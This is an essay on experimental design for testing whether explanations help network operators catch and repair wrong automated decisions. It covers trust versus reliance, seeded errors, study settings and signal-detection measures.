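# Measuring whether explanations help people correct automated systems in high-stakes operations

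## Trust, reliance and successful intervention

Automated systems make or recommend decisions in hospitals, aircraft, factories and computer networks, often with a person still responsible for the outcome. This person, the operator, either decides whether to accept the system's recommendations or monitors its actions and intervenes when it goes wrong. Designers often add an explanation of why the system reached a decision, such as the evidence it used, the factors it weighed or a written rationale. They hope that an operator who understands a decision will know when to overrule it. Researchers can test this by experiment if they distinguish between several things that people commonly call "trust".

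### The network operations centre

Network administrators are a useful example because much of their work is solving problems that automation has failed to solve. They work in, or on call for, a network operations centre, which oversees an organisation's network. Monitoring tools probe the devices, analyse the traffic and raise an alert when something looks abnormal. Automation then attempts a repair using predefined rules, and administrators handle the problems that remain.

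*Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider whose network linked 87 data centres by January 2025. In a typical week, the automation repairs 2,377 anomalies and operators handle 202. Operators therefore see about one anomaly in thirteen, and these are hard ones, because they reach operators only if the automation's rules could not fix them or they were unlike anything it had handled before. The alerts for an average incident total 26.4 megabytes. Finding the root cause often takes more than ten minutes, which already breaks the company's service-level agreements (its promises about how well the service will run), and the longest searches take over half an hour.

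Wang and colleagues describe an incident that began just after one in the morning, when monitoring reported heavy packet loss (data lost in transit) in one data centre. Within a few minutes, the links from a core router, A1, to two others, B2 and B3, were flapping (dropping and reconnecting), and B2 had stopped responding. The operators first suspected a recent service update, but ruled it out after checking the update history. They then examined the traffic figures and settled on B2, and traced traffic through it to make sure the fault was not in a neighbour such as B3. Twenty-two minutes after the first alert, they had isolated B2 by taking it out of the traffic's path.

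### Reviewing advice and supervising automation

Engineers have long wanted to take people out of this loop. In *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves*, Feamster and Rexford (2017) set out the goal of a "self-driving network" that would measure and control itself, and regretted that current practice left the operator in the loop. For now, the operator remains there in one of two roles.

An operator who reviews advice sees a proposal that takes effect only if somebody agrees to it. Alibaba's newer diagnosis tool, for example, ranks suspect devices and explains the ranking, but leaves the final decision to operators. An operator who supervises automation sees an action the system has already taken, which stands unless somebody notices a problem and reverses it.

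The difference between reviewing a system's proposals and supervising its actions matters most when the operator does nothing. If a reviewer is distracted, a bad proposal waits and causes only delay, but if a supervisor is distracted, a healthy router that the system cut off stays cut off. The reviewer is also prompted for each decision, whereas the supervisor has to notice that a decision needs questioning. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later work draws on, Lee and See report that people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks, including experienced pilots, did much worse. They add that an operator can watch an information-gathering system without relying on it, but can observe a system that carries out actions only by letting it act. Someone who switches to manual control therefore stops learning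 whether the automation would have coped.

A test therefore has to state which operator role it studies. Results may not carry over between roles, because an explanation that helps an operator judge a proposal might do nothing for a supervising operator who never looked at the screen. The supervising role has probably been studied less in network operations. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, rank AI systems for this work by their authority, from assistants that only read and summarise, through systems that draft changes, to controllers that apply changes and check the results. They found comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, and much less complete evidence as systems came closer to changing the network themselves.

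### The terms, applied to one wrong router

Suppose that on the night of the packet loss, an automated system had proposed isolating B3, when the faulty router was B2. Beside the proposal, the operator reads this explanation: "The link between B3 and A1 is flapping, and B3 has raised many alerts." The link really was flapping that night. An explanation can therefore cite a real symptom and still accompany the wrong answer.

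Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation where something is at stake. Lee and See place it in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which information and experience shape the operator's beliefs about the system, those beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect the intention.

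An operator relies on an automated decision by accepting it or leaving it in force. Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can see it, whereas trust cannot be seen. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that trust and reliance can each occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and reject one particular suggestion. Similarly, an operator who distrusts the diagnosis system may still isolate B3 because customers are complaining and the operator has no better idea.

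Appropriate reliance means accepting automated decisions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). Over-reliance is accepting a wrong decision, here the isolation of B3. Under-reliance is rejecting a right one, as when the system correctly names B2 and the operator spends another quarter of an hour looking elsewhere. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for these errors. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of disuse, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

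| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System proposes isolating B2 (right) | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: a needless intervention |
| System proposes isolating B3 (wrong) | Over-reliance: a missed failure | Appropriate rejection: a successful intervention only if the operator also repairs the fault in time |

An intervention is any rejection, stopping or correction of an automated decision. It can be correct without being successful, as the last cell of the table shows. An operator who refuses to isolate B3 has judged well, but the network is still losing packets. To succeed, the operator must also find B2 and deal with it within the time allowed. Experiments on advice usually end when the person rejects the advice. That is reasonable when the task is to label a picture or grade a loan application, where the right answer completes the work, but in a network the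 operator still has to repair the fault.

Researchers define "appropriate" reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it and found the definitions still fragmented. On one rival view, based on overall performance, a person who is right 50 per cent of the time should always accept the output of automation that is right 99 per cent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues, who discuss this view, reply that it depends on the kind of error. Always following the better performer is the best policy if the system's mistakes are random and leave no pattern for a person to find. If the mistakes are systematic, a person may learn to recognise them and should judge case by case.

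This distinction matters when testing explanations, because an explanation can help an operator catch an error only if something available to the operator distinguishes the error from a correct decision. An operator could have caught the wrong proposal about B3, since monitoring had already reported B2 unreachable and a traffic trace would have confirmed the fault. No operator could catch a mistake that looked identical to a correct diagnosis in every log, with or without an explanation.

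Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches the system's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also ask how finely trust follows differences in capability between functions and from moment to moment. If the diagnosis system is right in 90 cases out of 100, an operator who expects that rate is well calibrated overall but may still isolate B3, because the average does not show which ten diagnoses are wrong. To be calibrated case by case, the operator's trust would have to drop when, for example, several neighbouring routers show the same symptoms and the system has little basis for telling them apart.

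Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated decision instead of examining the evidence oneself. Raees and Papangelis list it among the causes of over-reliance, along with complacency, the drop in attention that comes with using a system that usually works. People can also over-rely on a system after examining the evidence. If one operator isolates B3 without opening the traffic data, and another studies the data for five minutes and still picks B3, both have over-relied, but only the first shows automation bias. A display that forces people to look at the data would probably do little for the second operator.

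### From explanation to restored service

An explanation succeeds only if the operator reads it, understands why the system chose B3, judges whether B3 is in fact the fault, and acts on that judgement, and service then returns. Each of these steps can fail separately.

Operators may not have time to read explanations. Wang and colleagues say that operators often have to finish an investigation before they have gone through all the available logs, and an explanation adds to their reading. Operators will also understand a decision less well if the explanation misstates the grounds for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own tool, where it is hard to tell in advance whether a correct ranking comes with a wrong explanation, or an incorrect ranking with a useful one.

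People most easily overlook the step from understanding to judging. An operator can understand that the system picked B3 because of its alerts and its flapping link without knowing whether B3 is broken. Finding that out requires a comparison with something outside the explanation, such as the state of B2. An operator who has judged correctly may still not act. Lee and See note that lack of time or trouble configuring a system can stop people from acting on an intention, and in a real centre the operator may also need a colleague's approval. Finally, an operator may reject B3 but isolate a third router that is just as healthy.

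A trust rating measures the operator's reported attitude to the system, not any of these events. That attitude may have improved because the explanation was clear, because it was fluent, or because the system has been right all week. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that researchers should measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing behaviour, and should not infer one from the other. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

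Other studies do find a loose connection. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a scale of trust and intention to rely correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed an AI system's advice, so the scores account for about 18 per cent of the variation in following advice. How often people follow advice measures only reliance, because it also counts the times they follow wrong advice.

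Attitudes can even suggest the opposite of how people behave. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while the others detected 18.7 per cent. This is only one result, but it is a reason not to infer vigilance from a questionnaire. Lee and See also describe a feedback loop in which operators check a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

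Trust still matters, because operators who distrust a good system will not use it. Wang and colleagues show explanations both to build trust and to gather feedback for improving the tool. But Lee and See advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and a higher average trust rating cannot show which of the two an explanation has produced.

### The question to test

An experiment can test the theory behind explanations by measuring whether operators correct more of a system's wrong decisions when they see an explanation, without also rejecting more of its right ones. Here, to correct a decision means to intervene successfully, repairing the fault in time.

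Both halves are necessary. An explanation that made operators suspicious of everything would prevent the isolation of B3 but delay the repair of B2 on the nights when the system was right. One that made them more willing to agree with the system would speed up the good repairs but let the bad ones through. The second danger seems more pressing, given the record so far. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) concludes that explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance, and that in many studies they made it worse.

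Testing only whether explanations increase acceptance of correct advice can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI system, some with explanations in ordinary language and some without. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. The experimenters caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

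Purely as an illustration, suppose those rates held in a network where the system is right 90 times in 100. Operators with explanations would handle about 71 of the 100 decisions correctly, compared with 67 without explanations, but they would still catch only about four of the system's ten errors, the same as without explanations.

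## Designing the test: comparisons, operators, incidents and setting

The simplest experiment that could answer this question gives two groups of operators the same incidents and the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and shows explanations to only one group. How informative the result is depends on what else differs between the groups, who the operators are, where the wrong recommendations come from, and how closely the test resembles a real on-call shift.

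### What to compare

A fuller design has four conditions. For the incident with routers B2 and B3, they would look like this:

| Condition | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | The usual monitoring data |
| Recommendation alone | The same data, plus "Isolate B3" |
| Recommendation with explanation | The same, plus "The link between B3 and A1 is flapping, and B3 has raised many alerts" |
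| Recommendation with uninformative explanation | The same recommendation, plus "The system compared the alerts and links of nearby routers, and B3 scored highest" |

Comparing operators who see only a recommendation with operators who see a recommendation and an explanation isolates the effect of the explanation, because nothing else differs. Comparing operators who work without the tool with operators who see both shows only whether the tool as a whole helps, but people can easily mistake this result for evidence about the explanation.

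Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran all of these conditions except the uninformative explanation. Their 102 online workers looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients. Some of them received advice from a simulated AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. People working alone got 46 per cent right, people who saw recommendations got 68 per cent, and people who also saw explanations got 74 per cent. The explanations therefore account for only 6 points of the 28-point gain over working alone. Even with explanations, people did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation.

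Those 6 points could still come from the content of the explanations or from the extra text, which may have made people pause and look again. Extra text can also make a system seem thorough and reduce people's vigilance. Comparing the real explanations with uninformative ones of equal length separates the effect of the content from the effect of the extra text. If operators catch as many errors with both, the content made no difference. The uninformative explanations have to be true and look like the real ones, or operators will learn to skip them.

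A centre that only needs to decide whether to switch explanations on could leave out the uninformative version. I would be more reluctant to drop the "operator alone" comparison, because it shows whether people could have solved the incident unaided and whether wrong advice made their performance worse.

Measuring how far advice moves people also requires a baseline of decisions made without it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared treatment choices with and without AI advice, separately for good and poor advice. Participants shifted towards the treatments that the system mentioned, and the size of the shift did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

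Operators in every condition need access to the same data. If the explanation quotes a traffic trace that operators in the other conditions cannot open, the experiment tests whether access to the trace helps.

### Who takes part

Most of the evidence on appropriate reliance comes from people who do not do the job being studied. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, with an average of 309 participants per study. Only half of the 22 list this as a limitation.

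Students and crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, but testing them can understate or overstate how much an explanation would help experts. A novice who reads that B3's link is flapping may not know that the fault could lie at the other end of the link, and so have no reason to doubt the recommendation. An explanation may also teach a novice something that any administrator already knows. Experts may also have deeply ingrained ways of reaching decisions and be reluctant to use AI advice at all, as Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Who Goes First?*

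Novices such as students may be adequate participants for studying general features of attention. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, forensic science trainees and novices missed similar shares of their targets, and both groups missed more when targets were less common. Students may also help reveal that a screen is confusing before experts spend time on it. They are a poor choice for testing whether the content of a network explanation helps someone judge a network fault.

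A network operations centre may have only a few dozen qualified people, and the usual remedy for such a small sample is to collect many decisions from each person. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists each judge 33 possible findings in 40 X-ray images, or 1,320 judgements per person. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,440 decisions by 23 experienced quiz players about whether to adopt AI suggestions.

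Despite these totals, the number of people still limits what the experiment can show, because a radiologist's tendency to agree with the machine affects all 1,320 of that person's judgements. Fogliato and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole participants instead of single judgements. Before the study, they estimated its power, the chance of detecting the difference they were looking for, at only about 60 per cent. They also balanced their two groups by years of experience and by previous work labelling images for AI. Such balancing matters more in small groups, where chance could easily put most of the experienced radiologists in one group.

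Operators are scarce, and a test needs fewer of them if each serves in several conditions, because operators are then compared with themselves. Each condition needs different incidents of similar difficulty. Half the operators should start with explanations and half without, and each set of incidents should appear equally often in both conditions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), everybody moved from plain AI support to support with an added feature, so practice could account for some of any improvement. Practice can have a large effect, as it did for the quiz teams, whose share of wrong answers fell from 28 to 18 per cent over successive rounds.

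Balancing the order of conditions does not remove every carry-over effect. An operator who learns from explanations that the system tends to attribute a router's fault to its neighbour will still know this when working without explanations. Earlier errors also affect later behaviour. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it on a task with a 50-cent reward. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Each condition should therefore contain the same number of errors.

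The same operators can reasonably work both with and without explanations if the explanations teach them little that lasts. Comparing only their first blocks, before anyone switches, gives a rough check on this. The uninformative explanation needs a separate group of operators, because anyone who has seen real explanations will recognise it as filler.

### Incidents with known answers

Every incident needs a known right answer so that researchers can tell which recommendations were wrong. The surest way to get one is to cause the fault deliberately. An experimenter who breaks B2 in a test network knows that B2 is the answer. For past incidents, several people should work out the cause independently, without seeing what the system recommended, and allow for more than one contributing cause.

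A vote among experts can be an unreliable standard. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, a finding counted as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it. But those radiologists agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experimenters had picked images that divided opinion, to make the task hard. Some of the AI system's answers that were counted as errors may therefore have been correct.

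*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a study of breast screening, had firmer evidence of the correct diagnoses. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the healthy patients had gone at least two years without a sign of disease. In a network, the closest equivalent to a biopsy is the repair. If packet loss stops when B2 is taken out of the traffic's path and, in a laboratory, returns when B2 is put back, the diagnosis is hard to dispute.

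### Seeded errors

A good system makes too few mistakes to study in a short test. If it is right 90 per cent of the time and each operator handles 20 randomly chosen incidents, the average operator sees two wrong recommendations and about one operator in eight sees none. The experimenter therefore has to add wrong recommendations on purpose, called seeded errors, which also ensure that every operator faces the same mistakes.

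Buçinca and colleagues put six errors among 24 questions, always at positions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, but varied which meal appeared at those positions. Everyone saw the errors after the same number of questions, and no single difficult photograph could determine the result. A network test could also fix the positions of the errors and shuffle the incidents for each operator.

The test should preferably use errors that the real system has made. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI system, which gives the experimenter control but may produce errors unlike any that operators will meet.

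The explanations attached to the errors matter just as much. In the meal experiment, an explanation could reveal the mistake. When the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, anyone who compared its example pictures with the photograph could see the error. The network equivalent would be an explanation that B3 is unreachable when the dashboard shows it responding. Operators should catch such errors if they read the explanation, so a test made up entirely of them would make explanations seem more helpful than they are.

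Some seeded errors need plausible explanations. For example, an explanation might truthfully state that B3's link is flapping, and operators could find the error only by checking B2. The test should also include correct recommendations with weak explanations, because otherwise operators could score well by rejecting every poorly explained recommendation. In every case, operators must have access to the evidence they need to tell whether the recommendation is correct.

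### How rare errors change vigilance

Seeding more errors gives more chances to observe a successful intervention but makes the test less like the job. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Laboratory search tasks typically contain a target half the time, whereas in breast screening, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

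Evans and colleagues measured the effect in a working hospital by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening queue. They spread these over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1 per cent of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in normal work.

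The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have lowered the radiologists' motivation. The number of cancers seems the more likely explanation, especially as controlled experiments show the same pattern.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed one such experiment, in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 per cent of the cancerous ones. Taking a majority vote among seven students made the results worse, because the students were all biased in the same direction. Centres that rely on a second signature may face a similar problem,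 since two operators who are both used to a system that is nearly always right may overlook the same mistake.

The effect is not universal. In *Determining the efficacy of visual inspections at detecting non-biosecurity–compliant goods*, inspectors searched bags of plastic models for marked ones, and the number of marked models had no significant effect overall. It mattered only for marks of intermediate visibility, where inspectors succeeded 80 per cent of the time when marked models were more common and 67 per cent when they were rarer. In both conditions, they found nearly all the obvious marks and few of the faint ones. If the same pattern holds for wrong recommendations, their rarity will matter most for errors that are moderately hard to spot.

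Rarity seems mainly to change how much suspicion people need before they act, not how well they can tell real problems from false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added fake targets to a simulated screening task. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 per cent, and they got no better at telling targets from non-targets. A network test full of errors could likewise make operators quicker to reject all recommendations, including correct ones.

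No single proportion of errors is correct, but about a quarter, as in the meal experiment, seems a sensible starting point for comparing conditions. It yields enough errors to count without making it obvious that operators should distrust the system. Operators would probably miss a larger share of errors at work than in such a test. Explanations may also help less at work, because an operator who expects one error in four has more reason to read them than one who expects one in fifty. A longer second test with few errors would show whether explanations still help when errors are rare.

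### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

In a one-step protocol, the operator sees the incident and the recommendation together. In a two-step protocol, the operator first records a judgement, then sees the recommendation and may revise. Raees and Papangelis found the two-step form in 20 of their 22 studies and the one-step form in four; some studies used both.

The two-step form is popular because it records changes of mind. If an operator correctly names B2, sees the recommendation to isolate B3 and switches, the advice clearly did harm. In a one-step test, an operator who isolates B3 may have followed the system or may have made the same mistake independently. Only a comparison with operators who had no advice can show how often each happens on average, and it can't show which happened in an individual case.

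But asking for a judgement first changes the behaviour under study. Fogliato and colleagues assigned 11 of their radiologists to a one-step protocol and eight to a two-step protocol, in which they recorded an initial judgement. When the AI system flagged a finding, the one-step group reported it 71 per cent of the time and the two-step group 65 per cent. The two-step group rarely changed their initial judgements. They revised 70 of 10,560, and these revisions amounted to about 5 per cent of the judgements where they had disagreed with the system.

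The two-step group deferred less to both good and bad advice. On the findings where the right answer was least in dispute, it was more accurate than the one-step group when the system was wrong (66 against 62 per cent) and less accurate when the system was right (94 against 96 per cent). With 19 participants, none of these differences is secure. Other research summarised in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) points the same way. People who see the advice first are faster and more confident, while those who decide first rely less on wrong recommendations. Fogliato and colleagues, however, found that deciding first took no longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image.

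If operators seldom revise their judgments whatever they see, even a good explanation can't help much, and researchers may wrongly conclude from the test that explanations have no effect.

In a three-step version, operators answer before the advice, again after the bare recommendation, and once more after the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used this design to see what the explanation added within a single decision. One drawback is that operators have already committed themselves twice before they see the explanation. The design also needs many trials, since advice can change an answer only when the two differ. In one analysis, 27 participants supplied 206 cases of disagreement. Participants who had been more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the system's.

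Some experimenters make sure that people read the explanation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to pick out the features that the AI system had highlighted before they could give a final answer. This method can show whether an explanation works when people read it, but not whether a tired administrator working at night would read it.

The best protocol for estimating the effect on real work is the one the centre will use. If recommendations arrive with the alert, that is the one-step protocol. An experimenter who also wants to trace changes of mind can run the two-step protocol with a separate group. Neither protocol fits well for operators who supervise automation, because the system acts before anyone gives an opinion. These operators need a test in which the system's actions scroll past among other work, without being asked whether each action was right.

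Asking operators to think aloud can distort results in a similar way. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people talk through the meal task, that group preferred one of two styles of explanation, while people who had worked in silence preferred the other. The experimenters suspect talking made people think harder about the explanations. Interviewing operators after the test avoids this problem.

### Why predicting the system's output is a poor substitute

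Experimenters sometimes replace the real task with a proxy task, in which people read an explanation and predict what the system will decide. This is quick to run, needs no expertise, and measures whether people understand how the system behaves. But an operator who can predict that the system will name B3 may still not know that B2 is broken.

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether the substitution works. In the proxy version of the meal task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI system would decide. One style of explanation showed similar meals as examples, and the other listed the ingredients the system had recognised. People predicted correctly 64 per cent of the time with either style.

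On the real task, by contrast, people who saw examples answered correctly 63 per cent of the time when the system was wrong, compared with 48 per cent for people who saw lists of ingredients. A designer who relied on the proxy would have missed this 15-point difference in the cases where the operator matters most. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a real decision can ignore it and accept the recommendation.

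### Where to run the test

A test can take place in a laboratory, on the live network, or in a setting between the two. Bilal and colleagues describe a similar range for evaluating AI agents in network operations, from replaying records to letting the agent make changes on a small part of a running system. The table adapts their range to tests of operators.

| Setting | Realism | Risk to service | Cost | Main weakness |
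|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated network | Real tools and commands, artificial traffic | None | High to build, low to repeat | Operators know it is a test and expect faults |
| Replay of past incidents | Real symptoms and logs | None | Low, apart from establishing causes | Cannot show the results of actions nobody took |
| Shadowing live incidents | Real incidents as they unfold | Low | A second operator's time, over months | Few errors, and no repair to observe |
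| Staged rollout | The actual job | Real | Long and hard to organise | Changing incidents, learning, colleagues who talk |
| Unannounced drills | The actual job, with invented errors | Moderate | Careful engineering for every drill | Drills change how suspicious operators are |

An emulated network, which runs copies of the routers' software on ordinary computers, is the only setting here that combines known faults, freedom to make mistakes and a repair that either works or does not. Bilal and colleagues argue for injecting faults because real incidents are rare, costly and unevenly observed. They sketch a test with 20 harmful changes and 20 healthy ones, in which an agent reverses 18 of the harmful changes and two of the healthy ones. The agent's overall reversal rate of 50 per cent would be meaningless, since an agent that reversed changes at random could achieve the same rate. For the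 same reason, an emulated test of human operators needs correct system actions as well as wrong ones.

Replay is cheaper and uses real symptoms, but the records contain only what followed from the actions operators took during the incident. If a participant chooses to restart B2 instead of isolating it, the logs cannot show whether traffic would have recovered. Replay therefore suits tests of diagnosis better than tests of repair. Participants must not have worked on the original incident, and preferably should not have heard about it.

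In shadowing, the operator on duty handles a live incident as usual while a colleague sees the system's recommendation and records what they would do. The colleague has no power to act, so their decisions can't break the network. The incidents are current and errors occur at their natural rate, but collecting enough errors takes a long time. The colleague must not be able to see or hear the duty operator's solution.

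A staged rollout gives explanations to some teams or shifts before others. It is the most direct test of what happens at work, but also the easiest to misread, because a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of explanations from other causes of improvement. If a centre switches explanations on in March and updates its routers' software in April, missed failures may fall because the new software causes fewer confusing incidents. Operators also get better with practice, and those who have explanations pass on what they learn to colleagues who do not.

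Choosing at random which shifts or sites are first to receive explanations makes the comparison much fairer. Randomising by incident controls even better for changes in the mix of incidents, but it exposes the same operators to both displays, so the effects of one can carry over to their work with the other. Even then, nobody can observe how the same incident would have gone with the other display. The experimenter therefore has to compare groups of incidents and cannot judge the explanation by a single spectacular rescue.

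In live work, a recommendation may also be recorded as correct by coincidence, for example if operators accept a recommendation to isolate B3 and the packet loss happens to stop by itself. Reviewers should check a random sample of accepted recommendations, including those that nobody complained about.

Unannounced drills put seeded errors into ordinary work. The hospital study by Evans and colleagues is a good model. They gave each inserted mammogram a fictitious name and history and blocked it from official interpretation. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported recognising an inserted case. A network drill would need an equally reliable block, so that an operator who accepts the false recommendation to isolate B3 does not disconnect a healthy router. Drills should also stop whenever a serious real incident begins.

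Evaluators should count needless interventions during drills as well as caught errors. Otherwise, a drill that leaves administrators suspicious of every recommendation could look like a success. The field experiment in *Informing, simulating experience, or both* studied how employees of a ministry responded to phishing risks, but it had no data on how often they reported genuine emails. The department that would have received those reports did not mention a problem, which is weak evidence that there was none.

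Feedback after drills can also change behaviour. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, which mixes images with known answers into the unlabelled work and gives people feedback on them. They kept cancerous cells at 20 per cent of the unlabelled images but raised them from 20 to 50 per cent of the feedback images. People then missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms in the unlabelled work. A centre might want this effect in training, but it interferes with measurement, so the experimenter should withhold feedback until the end or give it equally in every condition.

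For most centres, an emulated network is probably the best setting for the main comparison because it is the safest way to observe a complete repair. A few drills can then test whether the result holds when operators are not expecting errors.

### Stakes, time and training

Participants in an experiment do not face the real consequences of their mistakes, so experimenters often use money or competition to make mistakes matter. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time and operators earn a fixed sum per correct decision, somebody who accepts everything without looking earns 90 per cent of the maximum. It is better to deduct money for each minute of simulated outage, so that missed failures and needless interventions cost roughly what they would cost the business. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward diminished the prevalence effect, so a large bonus for catching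 errors could make operators more watchful in the test than they are at work.

The test should also reproduce the pressure of the job. An operator with no deadline has time to read every explanation, so the test should set a time limit. One taken from the centre's own service-level agreements is easy to justify. Operators should also have other tasks to do, because in the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, people caught failures much more easily when monitoring was their only task.

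Participants need enough training that the test does not just measure who has learned to use the interface. Fogliato and colleagues held a one-hour orientation session, then required participants to correctly answer ten questions about the task and the AI system before they could begin. Operators in every condition should get the same practice and the same information about how often the system is right. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of explanations may come from the briefing that accompanied them.

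### Consent and advance registration

Seeding errors in a drill involves some deception of employees at work. Evans and colleagues got written consent to their study in advance without revealing which cases they had inserted. Operators can similarly agree to receive occasional test recommendations at unknown times over the coming months. Afterwards they should learn which recommendations were false, or they may go on distrusting the system for mistakes it never made. Managers should not see individual results, because administrators who fear for their jobs will reject anything doubtful and the results will reflect that fear.

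Before collecting data, the experimenters should register their plan publicly or with an independent party. The plan should name successful interventions and needless interventions as the main outcomes and set the time limit for a repair. It should also specify the seeded errors, the number of operators, the reasons for excluding anyone and the statistical analysis. The experiment produces dozens of possible comparisons, and with enough of them one will favour explanations by chance.

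Anthis and colleagues registered their predictions before testing 577 people. They correctly predicted that seeing more errors would make people less willing to use the AI tool. They also predicted that errors on easy tasks would put people off more than errors on hard tasks, but found no significant difference. Task difficulty did seem to matter for one subgroup, people who rarely or never consume content about AI. The researchers reported the failed prediction and labelled the subgroup result exploratory. Without a registered plan, they could have left out the failed prediction and led with the subgroup result.

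## Measuring successful intervention

When a test ends, the experimenter knows which automated decisions were wrong and which ones each operator accepted or rejected. Each decision has one of four outcomes. The operator can catch a wrong decision by rejecting it, miss a wrong decision by accepting it, accept a right decision, or reject a right decision needlessly. The table shows how often each outcome occurs for three imaginary operators who each review 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong.

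| | Operator P | Operator Q | Operator R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Right decisions accepted | 90 | 82 | 76 |
| Right decisions needlessly rejected | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Agreement with the system | 100% | 84% | 84% |

P and Q are equally accurate, but P misses every error while Q misses two. Q and R agree with the system equally often, but half of Q's rejections are justified, compared with only one in eight of R's.

 

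Accuracy and agreement rates both hide missed failures. The system's right decisions greatly outnumber its wrong ones, so people can raise their accuracy by agreeing with it more often. Agreement rates count accepting a wrong decision the same as accepting a right one.

Both problems appear in experiments. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded, some of them using an AI assistant that quoted the case files. For defects that should have reduced the sum awarded, accuracy was 90 per cent without the assistant and 91 per cent with it, but the share of defective cases that students caught rose from 61 per cent (11 of 18) to 94 per cent (17 of 18). The six additional catches barely affected accuracy because these defects were rare, and a few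 extra needless rejections offset part of the gain.

Accuracy can also rise while people catch fewer errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. The simplest display showed a single recommendation, and the fullest added separate assessments of the photographs and specifications, with explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.8 per cent with the simplest display to 66.9 per cent with the fullest, but the share of wrong recommendations that people rejected fell from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent.

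### Sensitivity and threshold

A test should therefore report two rates: H, the share of wrong decisions that operators reject, and F, the share of right decisions that they reject. Operators can raise H just by rejecting more of everything, which also raises F. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates this general readiness to intervene from the ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones:

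d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

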